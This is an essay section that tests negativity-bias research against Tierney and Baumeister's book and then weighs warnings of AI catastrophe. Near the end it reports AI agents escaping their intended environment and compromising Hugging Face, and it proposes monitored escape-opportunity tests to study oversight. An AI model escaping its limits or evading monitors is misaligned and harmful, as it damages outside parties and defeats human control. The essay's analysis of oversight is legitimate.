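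The first and third assumptions are reasonable cautions. The second is a claim about every crisis, and Tierney's own use of it shows why that is risky. In mid-2020 he told City Journal that Covid-19 was a serious problem and that people were right to fear it. But he also said that politicians, journalists and experts had obsessed over worst cases "that were never realistic", and that the resulting policies were deadlier than the virus. He gave no figures for this. The official American death toll was then under 200,000 and passed a million in 2022.

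In the same interview, Tierney himself warned that the outrage over George Floyd's death would cause many more deaths, as cities cut police budgets and officers avoided confrontations. Anyone applying the second assumption would have discounted this warning, but murders in the United States rose by almost 30% in 2020. Tierney was right to expect more killings, though he may have been wrong about the cause, which researchers still dispute.

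### Whether bad news attracts an audience

"Bad Is Stronger Than Good" (2001) treated the appeal of bad news as common knowledge. Researchers have since tested it, and the results are not consistent enough to support the argument in *The Power of Bad*.

The broadest test, *Cross-national evidence of a negativity bias in psychophysiological reactions to news* (Soroka, Fournier and Nir, 2019), measured the bodily reactions of more than 1,100 people in 17 countries on six continents. According to the University of Michigan's *News consumers differ widely in their preferences for negative or positive content*, participants watched seven BBC World News stories in random order while sensors on their fingers recorded their pulse and how well their skin conducted electricity. Skin conducts better when people sweat, so conductance is a measure of arousal. On average, people reacted more strongly to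 the negative stories, but individuals varied widely, and the effect on skin conductance was statistically significant in only nine of the 17 countries. Soroka and his co-authors suggested that journalists might reconsider the maxim "if it bleeds, it leads".

Dubèl, Schumacher and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating and Extending Soroka, Fournier, and Nir*, repeated the skin-conductance test in the Netherlands with 97 people and four of the original clips. They registered their hypotheses after collecting the data but before analysing it. Negative news raised skin conductance by less than half as much as in the original study, and the effect was not statistically significant. It also did not differ significantly from the original estimate, so the replication neither confirms nor overturns the finding. The muscle that draws the eyebrows together was more active during negative stories, a sign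 of unpleasant feeling. However, participants rated the positive stories as more arousing, at 6.45 against 4.76 on a nine-point scale.

Both studies have the problem of matching good and bad events in magnitude. In the Dutch experiment, the negative clips showed a Peruvian town burning down and food shortages in Niger. The positive ones showed zoo gorillas released into the wild and an 11-year-old who makes stop-motion films. A burning town is a much bigger event than a child's hobby, so a stronger reaction to it might have little to do with valence. Participants also couldn't choose what to watch, so their reactions don't show whether people would choose bad news, as a business that sells it needs them to.

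Headline experiments measure that choice directly. Upworthy, a website known for viral stories, randomly showed visitors different headlines for the same story and counted the clicks. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 12,448 of these trials from 2013 to 2015, with 53,699 headlines and about 2.8 million clicks. In a headline of average length, each extra negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, while each positive word lowered it by about 1%. Every comparison was between headlines for the same story, so differences between the events can't explain the result.

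This is the best evidence for the book's first step, but the effect is small. The average click rate was 1.39%, so a 2.3% increase means about three extra clicks per 10,000 views. Other features of a headline can matter far more. In one trial, all four headlines contained a negative word, and their click rates ranged from 0.66% to 1.10%.

The results for particular emotions fit the book's argument less well. Robertson and colleagues had predicted that words expressing fear, anger and sadness would all attract clicks. Words expressing sadness did, but those expressing anger had no clear effect, and those expressing fear reduced clicks. Upworthy marketed itself as a positive outlet, so its readers may not be typical, and its trials couldn't test whether people prefer frightening events to pleasant ones.

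People may also click on different stories in private than they respond to in public. Talaga, Batorski and Wojcieszak (2025), in *Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement*, used software to classify 6.08 million Facebook posts by 97 news organisations in six countries. They estimated that 12.6% of posts were negative. Negative posts received about 15% fewer reactions and 13% fewer comments than other posts, with no clear overall difference in shares. These comparisons are between different stories, so, unlike the Upworthy trials, they can't isolate the effect of tone. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* (2024) reports the opposite pattern for links that users post themselves.

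Tierney and Baumeister knew that social media complicated their case. According to the review at AIER, they write that "if it bleeds, it leads" doesn't hold on social media, and they cite a study in which Twitter users shared negative *New York Times* articles less often than positive ones. This is encouraging, as they say, but it also means the reward for spreading bad news depends on where someone spreads it.

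### From attention to belief and policy

Even a strong taste for bad news wouldn't show that journalists exaggerate, because an accurate report of a disaster is also negative. One way to test for exaggeration is to compare how different outlets cover the same event. Talaga and colleagues cite an analysis by Sacerdote and colleagues (2020) in which 91% of American outlets' stories about Covid-19 were negative, against 54% elsewhere. The large gap suggests that editors' choices affected the tone, although the pandemic also went differently in different countries. It doesn't show which outlets were more accurate. Talaga and colleagues also found that American outlets' political posts on Facebook were less negative than the average in the other five countries.

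There is good evidence that the public overestimates some dangers. *Efficient Randomized Experiments Using Foundation Models* (2025) reuses data from a survey experiment on terrorism, whose designers put an American's risk of dying in a terrorist attack at about 1 in 3.5 million a year. Yet over 40% of Americans consistently think that they or their relatives are likely to be victims. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because people may be thinking of injuries as well as deaths, and of a lifetime rather than a year. But even for a family of five over 80 years, the chance of a death is only about 1 in 9,000. The figures don't show who caused the fear, which may come from people's own memories of the September 11 attacks rather than from politicians.

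In *Negative news exposure does not affect risk or ambiguity aversion*, Garcia Campos and Lempert (2025) report two studies that tested whether bad news makes people more cautious. They randomly assigned participants to watch a news video about either a car crash or train schedules. Participants then chose repeatedly between a certain $5 and a gamble for more, sometimes knowing the odds and sometimes with part of the odds hidden. The crash video worsened people's moods in both studies but didn't make them more cautious in either. In the larger study, with 229 participants, those who watched the crash video took 48.1% of the gambles with known odds, and the others took 47.7%.

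This counts against the idea that bad news makes people timid in general. But it is a weak test of the book's claim, which is about years of coverage and fear of the particular danger covered. A better test would measure whether people who see more reports of crashes overestimate the risk of driving, and whether they then support stricter laws.

*Framing social policy preferences*, a 2026 review, concludes that the role of the negativity bias in support for policies "remains unclear". In one of the experiments it covers, researchers told some Americans that privatising Social Security, the state pension system, would raise their income, and others that it would lower their income by the same amount. The predicted loss didn't affect opinions more than the predicted gain, and only the gain made a significant difference compared with no information. The researchers suspected that many people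 already expected to lose, so the bad news added little. In another experiment, some people read that about 20% of the population lacked adequate access to healthcare, and others that about 80% had it. Neither version changed how much priority they thought the government should give the problem.

These experiments concern welfare policy, and fear of terrorists or disease may work differently. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, another 2026 paper, is more sympathetic to the book's account of the media. It argues that newsrooms have long favoured drama and negativity, and that ranking algorithms now reproduce and often intensify this preference. It brings a similar charge against social psychology, Baumeister's own field. But the paper rests partly on the studies of bodily reactions and headlines, which measure attention. A general finding about attention can't show whether a remedy does more harm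 than the threat, because that differs from policy to policy.

### How reviewers received the book

Several prominent psychologists praised Tierney and Baumeister's book in its publicity. Martin Seligman, a founder of positive psychology, called it "the most important book at the borderland of psychology and politics" that he had read, and Steven Pinker said that it could restore balance to a reader's view of the world. Independent reviews are a better guide, since publishers collect endorsements to sell books. Kirkus Reviews (2019) called the book a solid primer but doubted that it was reasonable to ask doomsayers to bet their own money on something like climate change. The reviewer at AIER thought the chapter on the Crisis Crisis was the best in the book and wanted pundits of every political persuasion to read it.

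Cooperman found the complaint about merchants of bad hard to dispute but warned that too much optimism is denial. Lezard, writing in *The Spectator* after the Australian bushfires of 2019 and 2020, was the least persuaded of these reviewers. He mocked the book's treatment of climate change and pointed out that the boy who cried wolf was eventually right.

Stuart Jeffries, who reviewed the book for *The Guardian*, criticised its politics as reactionary. Farsides put this charge to Baumeister and Tierney, citing their call for "less carrot and more stick" in education, their preference for competition over collaboration, and their suggestion that people only imagine that terrorism, nuclear weapons or climate change could threaten civilisation. Baumeister replied that neither of them was ultra-conservative and that their views spanned the normal political spectrum. Tierney, who took "reactionary"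 to mean resisting change and progress, answered that the book documents three centuries of improvement in human well-being. He said they both accept that all three dangers are real problems but expect people to deal with them as they have dealt with others.

Tierney responds to the charge of ignoring evidence about long-term progress, but not to the complaint about the recommendations. Longer lives and better nutrition are not evidence that pupils need more punishment, and someone can believe in progress while holding conservative views about schools or government.

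Tierney is a contributing editor at City Journal, a magazine published by the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank. In his 2020 interview there, he predicted that the pandemic would leave a larger, costlier and more dysfunctional government, and he hoped that urban voters would abandon progressive politicians. The book tells readers to be wary of people who profit from alarm, and a free-market magazine can profit from alarm about government, though his affiliation doesn't make the argument wrong.

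## Whether the bias justifies discounting warnings of catastrophe, including those about AI

If people overreact to bad news, and journalists and experts gain by supplying it, perhaps people should discount any prediction of catastrophe. Tierney recommends roughly this when he says that a crisis is never as bad as it sounds.

### The record of failed predictions

The best support for this advice comes from history. Tierney told Farsides that intellectuals have made mistaken predictions of doom ever since Thomas Malthus, the English economist who argued in 1798 that population would outgrow the food supply. Over the same period, human well-being has steadily improved. The political scientist Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, quotes H. G. Wells, who thought after the Second World War that the end of life was close, and Hans Morgenthau,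 who declared in 1979 that nothing could prevent a nuclear third world war. James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, lists similar predictions in *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*. They include a magazine's announcement in 1964 that the world had entered an age of famine, and warnings in the early 1970s that the Earth, which now has more than eight billion people, couldn't sustain four billion.

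The negativity bias could explain why predictions of catastrophe keep finding an audience. It also gives a reason to discount them. Suppose you think there is a 5% chance that some danger is real before you hear any warning. A careful expert warns of 90% of real dangers and 10% of imaginary ones, so her warning should raise your estimate to about 32%. An alarmist warns of 90% of real dangers and 60% of imaginary ones, so his warning should raise it only to about 7%.

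It therefore makes sense to discount the alarmist heavily. But his warning is still weak evidence of danger, so your estimate ends up above 5%. To lower it, you would need evidence about the danger itself.

The historical record is also less one-sided than these lists suggest, because they are collections of failed predictions. Lewis counts a pundit's 2019 forecast of a pandemic that would quickly kill tens of millions as a false alarm, on the grounds that Covid-19 killed seven million people in three years. But that figure covers only the deaths that countries reported. The World Health Organization estimated almost 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone, so preparing for the pandemic the pundit forecast would have been better than dismissing it.

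Lewis also concedes that nuclear war threatened humanity's existence, so Morgenthau was right about the danger even though he wrongly called such a war inevitable. Mueller agrees with a *New York Times* editorial that people can restrain a dangerous invention once they decide to. But they are unlikely to decide to if nobody warns them.

### Betting on the future

In January 2020 Tierney invited doomsayers to bet money against him and Baumeister on the website Long Bets. The doomsayers could choose any long-term measure of human well-being, such as life expectancy, literacy or violence, and any future date. Tierney and Baumeister would bet on continued improvement.

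Covid-19 was beginning to spread when he made the offer. According to United Nations estimates, global life expectancy fell from 72.6 years in 2019 to 70.9 in 2021, then recovered to 73.3 in 2024. In the United States it fell from 78.8 to 76.4 over the same two years and reached 79.0 in 2024. Tierney would have lost a bet on life expectancy in 2021 but won one on 2024. The upward trend resumed after the worst pandemic in a century, which is good evidence for his view of the dangers people have faced so far.

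The record of failed predictions is weaker evidence about new dangers than about familiar ones. The political scientist Yascha Mounk points out in *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists* that Malthus's theory described history well until he wrote, and then failed. Malthus, whom Tierney treats as the first of the false prophets, went wrong by trusting a long-term trend just as industrialisation was ending it.

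A bet on well-being also can't settle an argument about sudden extinction. *AI 2027*, a forecast that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, has one ending in which an AI cures most diseases and ends poverty before killing almost everyone in 2030. Steven Pinker ridicules this scenario in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). It may well be far-fetched, but Tierney's trend can't show that it is, because he would win every bet on life expectancy until the AI attacked.

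Survival is poor evidence about dangers that would leave no survivors. If 500 inhabited planets each had a 1% risk of extinction per century and another 500 each had a 50% risk, people would remain on about 495 of the safer planets and 250 of the dangerous ones after a century. Historians on all 745 could truthfully write that every prediction of extinction had failed. Each could reasonably conclude that her planet was probably one of the safer ones, but about a third would be wrong. Several centuries of survival would be stronger evidence of safety, but humanity has no such record of living with AI far more capable than itself. This argument doesn't apply to Malthus's or Morgenthau's predictions, because famines and wars usually leave many survivors.

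Someone who expects extinction can't profit from an ordinary bet on it, but he can if the other side pays first. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan made such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone. *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* says that Caplan paid $100 at once and that Yudkowsky must repay $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control has ended the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if biological humans are still walking around on the Earth's surface then.

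If p is the probability that AI ends the world by then, Yudkowsky receives $100 for certain and repays $200 with probability 1 − p. He breaks even when 100 = 200(1 − p), which gives p = 50%. Inflation doesn't change this, because the repayment rises with prices, but interest does. If Yudkowsky could invest the $100 at 2% a year above inflation, he would have about $129 by 2030, and his break-even probability would fall to about 35%. Caplan thinks of it mainly as a bet that interest rates, after inflation, will stay below 5.5%, the rate at which $100 would double by 2030.

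The bet therefore tests only people who think doom is both likely and near. Someone who puts the chance at 10% should refuse it, because she would expect to repay $180 for her $100. Again ignoring interest, a fair repayment for her would be $111, which would make the bet a low-interest loan over 13 years. Yudkowsky's acceptance isn't a precise measure of his beliefs either, because the terms record that he hoped to use Caplan's habit of winning bets to save the world.

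In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) announced a second wager, in which he paid Greg Colburn $250 in return for an inflation-adjusted $500 in 2030. Colburn has in effect borrowed at a real interest rate of about 19% a year or more. Caplan thinks a sincere AI doomer would borrow massively to enjoy his final years, and wrote that he had never met one who claimed to be doing so. This is a reasonable challenge to anyone who is nearly certain that the world will end by 2030. But a person who thinks the chance is 10% will probably have to repay the debt, so her decision not to borrow doesn't show that she is insincere.

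### Negativity bias in the debate over AI

Critics of AI warnings have cited negativity bias for several years. *How ‘Negativity Bias’ Skews the Conversation About Artificial Intelligence*, an early example published in June 2023 by the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, describes the bias as "our propensity to look for problems, whether they exist or not". This definition assumes much of what the post needs to prove. The 2001 paper is about how strongly people react to a bad thing of a given size, and people can overreact to a problem that exists.

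The post mentions Adam Smith, who thought pain was sharper than the corresponding pleasure, and the psychiatrist Iain McGilchrist, but not Baumeister. It is milder than its title suggests. It accepts that worrying helps people plan, calls AI a mixture of blessings and problems, and discusses lost jobs rather than extinction.

A more recent example is *AI Negativity Bias*, written in early 2026 by the newsletter writer Sahil Bloom. He had noticed a run of gloomy stories about AI, including an essay on the threat to office jobs that received 85 million views. He argues that negative stories attract clicks, so writers produce more of them and readers get a warped picture. Bloom doesn't cite Baumeister either. He relies on the 2023 analysis of Upworthy headlines, but in that analysis words expressing fear reduced clicks, which doesn't easily explain why frightening stories succeed. One of his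 examples was also a real event, in which the payments company Block decided to cut its workforce from 10,000 to 6,000.

Others make the same complaint without naming the bias. A *Wall Street Journal* column on the website of the Greek newspaper To Vima argues that AI experts who don't stress existential risk become invisible. In *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) describe news outlets competing for the most outlandish headline, a competition they think peaked with a *Time* cover about the end of humanity. A *Scientific American* article on why politicians and pundits spread gloom despite evidence of progress does mention the 2001 paper, but it isn't about AI.

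Alarm is also probably not the dominant response to AI. Mounk thinks much of the coverage in leading American outlets wrongly dismisses AI as incompetent, mere pattern-matching or economically unimportant. Wiggins (2026), in *Why Doesn't the Risk of AI Wiping Out Humanity Feel More Frightening?*, argues that the public is strangely calm. He asks readers to imagine a new kind of nuclear power that would provide cheap energy everywhere but have a 10% chance of killing everyone within 50 years. He thinks most people would reject it. Yet AI development continues at great speed, even though Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade above 10%.

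Wiggins attributes this to the affect heuristic, the tendency to judge a risk by the feelings it arouses. Nuclear power calls up images of bombs and meltdowns, while many people think of AI as a helpful program on their phone. He expects that view of AI to change only after an AI accident affects people's lives. If he is right, people may overreact to vivid dangers and neglect a larger one that is abstract.

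"Bad Is Stronger Than Good" identifies a near-exception to its claim, people's optimism about the future, which also suggests that they underestimate danger. But that optimism is mostly about their personal prospects. People tend to be gloomy about their society's future, and *Do emotional and social primers change the pessimism* (2026) reports that this gloom persisted in every experiment, whether participants had first seen positive, negative or neutral examples. Extinction would be both a personal and a collective misfortune, so it's hard to predict whether optimism or pessimism would dominate.

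### From emotional impact to probability

Suppose someone who trusts the Rule of Four hears an estimate of a 10% chance that everyone will die, and divides it by four to correct for the power of bad. That leaves 2.5%, or one chance in 40. With more than eight billion people alive, this means more than 200 million expected deaths, so even the discounted risk would be enormous.

The division is unfounded anyway, because the rule concerns how strongly bad events affect people, not how often they happen. If a doctor tells you that a lump has an 80% chance of being cancer, the news may upset you far more than good news would have pleased you. But the chance is still 80%, and it would be foolish to divide that figure by four and cancel the operation.

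A forecaster's pessimism could distort the estimate itself. To correct for that, you would need to check whether bad events have occurred less often than she predicted. The correction could be large or small, and there is no reason to expect it to be a factor of four.

Responding to warnings can make sense even if most are false alarms, as the evolutionary argument implies. Suppose an animal uses one unit of energy when it runs away, but loses 100 if it stays put when a predator is there. It should run whenever the chance of a predator is above 1%, even though it will usually be running from nothing. AEI suggests that such wariness was better suited to the savannah than to the security of the modern world. That may be true of criticism at work or a bad day on the stock market, but human extinction would be as irreversible as the animal's death.

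This is a reason to give a possible catastrophe more weight, but not to think it more likely. The response also has drawbacks. A long halt to AI development could delay medical treatments, and some people would die waiting for them. So to judge whether a policy is worthwhile, you need to estimate the risk and how much the policy would reduce it.

### Whether AI companies gain from their warnings

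Tierney and Baumeister tell readers to ask who profits from an alarm. In 2026 some of the loudest alarms about AI came from the companies that build it. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that on 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and government power to block training. He also proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a new model to develop the next one. The same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence.

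David Sacks, who co-chairs the American president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. He argued that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while the makers of many small, specialised models can't.

He has a point about audits and assessments, which cost a small company more in proportion to its size. The accusation fits the proposed wait less well, because the wait would most hinder the companies that are quickest to use one model to build the next. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had pushed back its release schedule and delayed training its next model by six weeks. If so, it lost time to competitors that no law was holding back. Sacks's side has self-interest too, since he comes from venture capital, an industry that invests in the startups he wants to protect.

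According to Moneywise's *What's 'doom trolling'*, Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, instead accuses AI companies of "doom trolling", by which he means solemnly describing the harm their products will do while acting helpless to prevent it. Other critics in the article say that fear makes a chatbot seem important and attracts investors. Events in 2026 give this some support. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported in September that the four biggest AI companies had endorsed slower development, even at a cost. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first appeal, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws, no real enforcement and models that were still becoming more powerful.

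But alarm has also caused the companies problems. Curi (2026) reported in *Washington's message to AI execs* that Washington was losing patience with AI leaders, who were becoming a political liability. Fortune (2026) reported that earlier in the year Anthropic had to suspend its two strongest models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of one of its own. A company that wanted only to sell its products would have reason to keep quiet about their dangers.

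The employees' letter of July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, is a better test, because its signers weren't speaking for their companies. It warned that AI development might accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It didn't call for an immediate slowdown, and it proposed no licences or audits that might burden a startup. Any later slowdown would affect the signers' own employers first.

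A copy of the list in akrolsmir (2026), *Pacing the Frontier*, shows 1,134 signatures by the end of the first day, 267 of them anonymous. An anonymous signer gains no fame from a warning. But many employees of AI companies own shares, and they could benefit if a slowdown protected the leading companies from rivals who were catching up. Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, repeats an estimate that about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed, against 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google and its AI laboratory. Signing probably took little courage at Anthropic, because its chief executive signed and the company endorsed the letter.

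The letter is also less frightening than what many of its supporters believe. It never mentions extinction, which Zvi praises because the omission let people with different views of the risk sign. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, complained that the letter downplayed the danger. Someone who profits from fear would be more likely to exaggerate the danger.

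O'Callahan (2026), in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, says he signed the statement because he agreed with it, and he believes that everyone he knows who signed it is sincere. The letter's modest request and the anonymous signatures make this plausible, but sincere people can be wrong about a danger. A warning can also be true when the people giving it profit from it, as when smoke alarm companies warn about house fires.

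### What evidence about the danger would have to show

A serious case for expecting an AI catastrophe has to show that AI systems could do enormous harm, that they might act against their developers' intentions, and that people might fail to stop them. A directly relevant incident occurred in the summer of 2026, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). OpenAI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its work on new models. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Alignment means getting an AI to pursue its developers' aims.

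The incident shows that AI systems can break out of their limits and harm an outside company, but not that they could defeat every human attempt to stop them. In this case, people did respond. A prediction of extinction would need evidence that such failures are becoming harder to detect or reverse as the systems improve.

The *Wall Street Journal* columnist disputes the danger itself, which is more useful than another reference to human gloom. An electric switch has to work millions of times in ordinary uses before anyone installs it in a nuclear power plant, and the columnist expects people to test AI in the same way before trusting it with weapons. This argument depends on AI systems acquiring only the powers that people choose to give them, but the agents that compromised Hugging Face had already gone beyond those. It also depends on good behaviour in tests predicting good behaviour elsewhere,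 and one of the letter's signers at Google DeepMind wrote that nobody can yet test whether an AI will keep behaving well when it matters.

Mueller also complains that people who predict a 10% chance of extinction can never be proved wrong. If humanity is still here in ten years, he writes, they will be free to claim that they were "90 percent right". He is right that survival alone wouldn't refute them, but they can also predict what should happen sooner. In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, Valentine (2025) proposed that people worried about AI seriously reconsider their focus on doom if the situation in 2028 feels much as it did in 2025. Valentine admits that this standard is vague, but researchers could set more exact ones. They could give each new model opportunities to escape its limits, with no sign that anyone was monitoring it, and record how often it took them and how often the monitors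 noticed. Forecasters should lower their estimates if escapes became rarer as models grew more capable, and raise them if models evaded the monitors more and more often.
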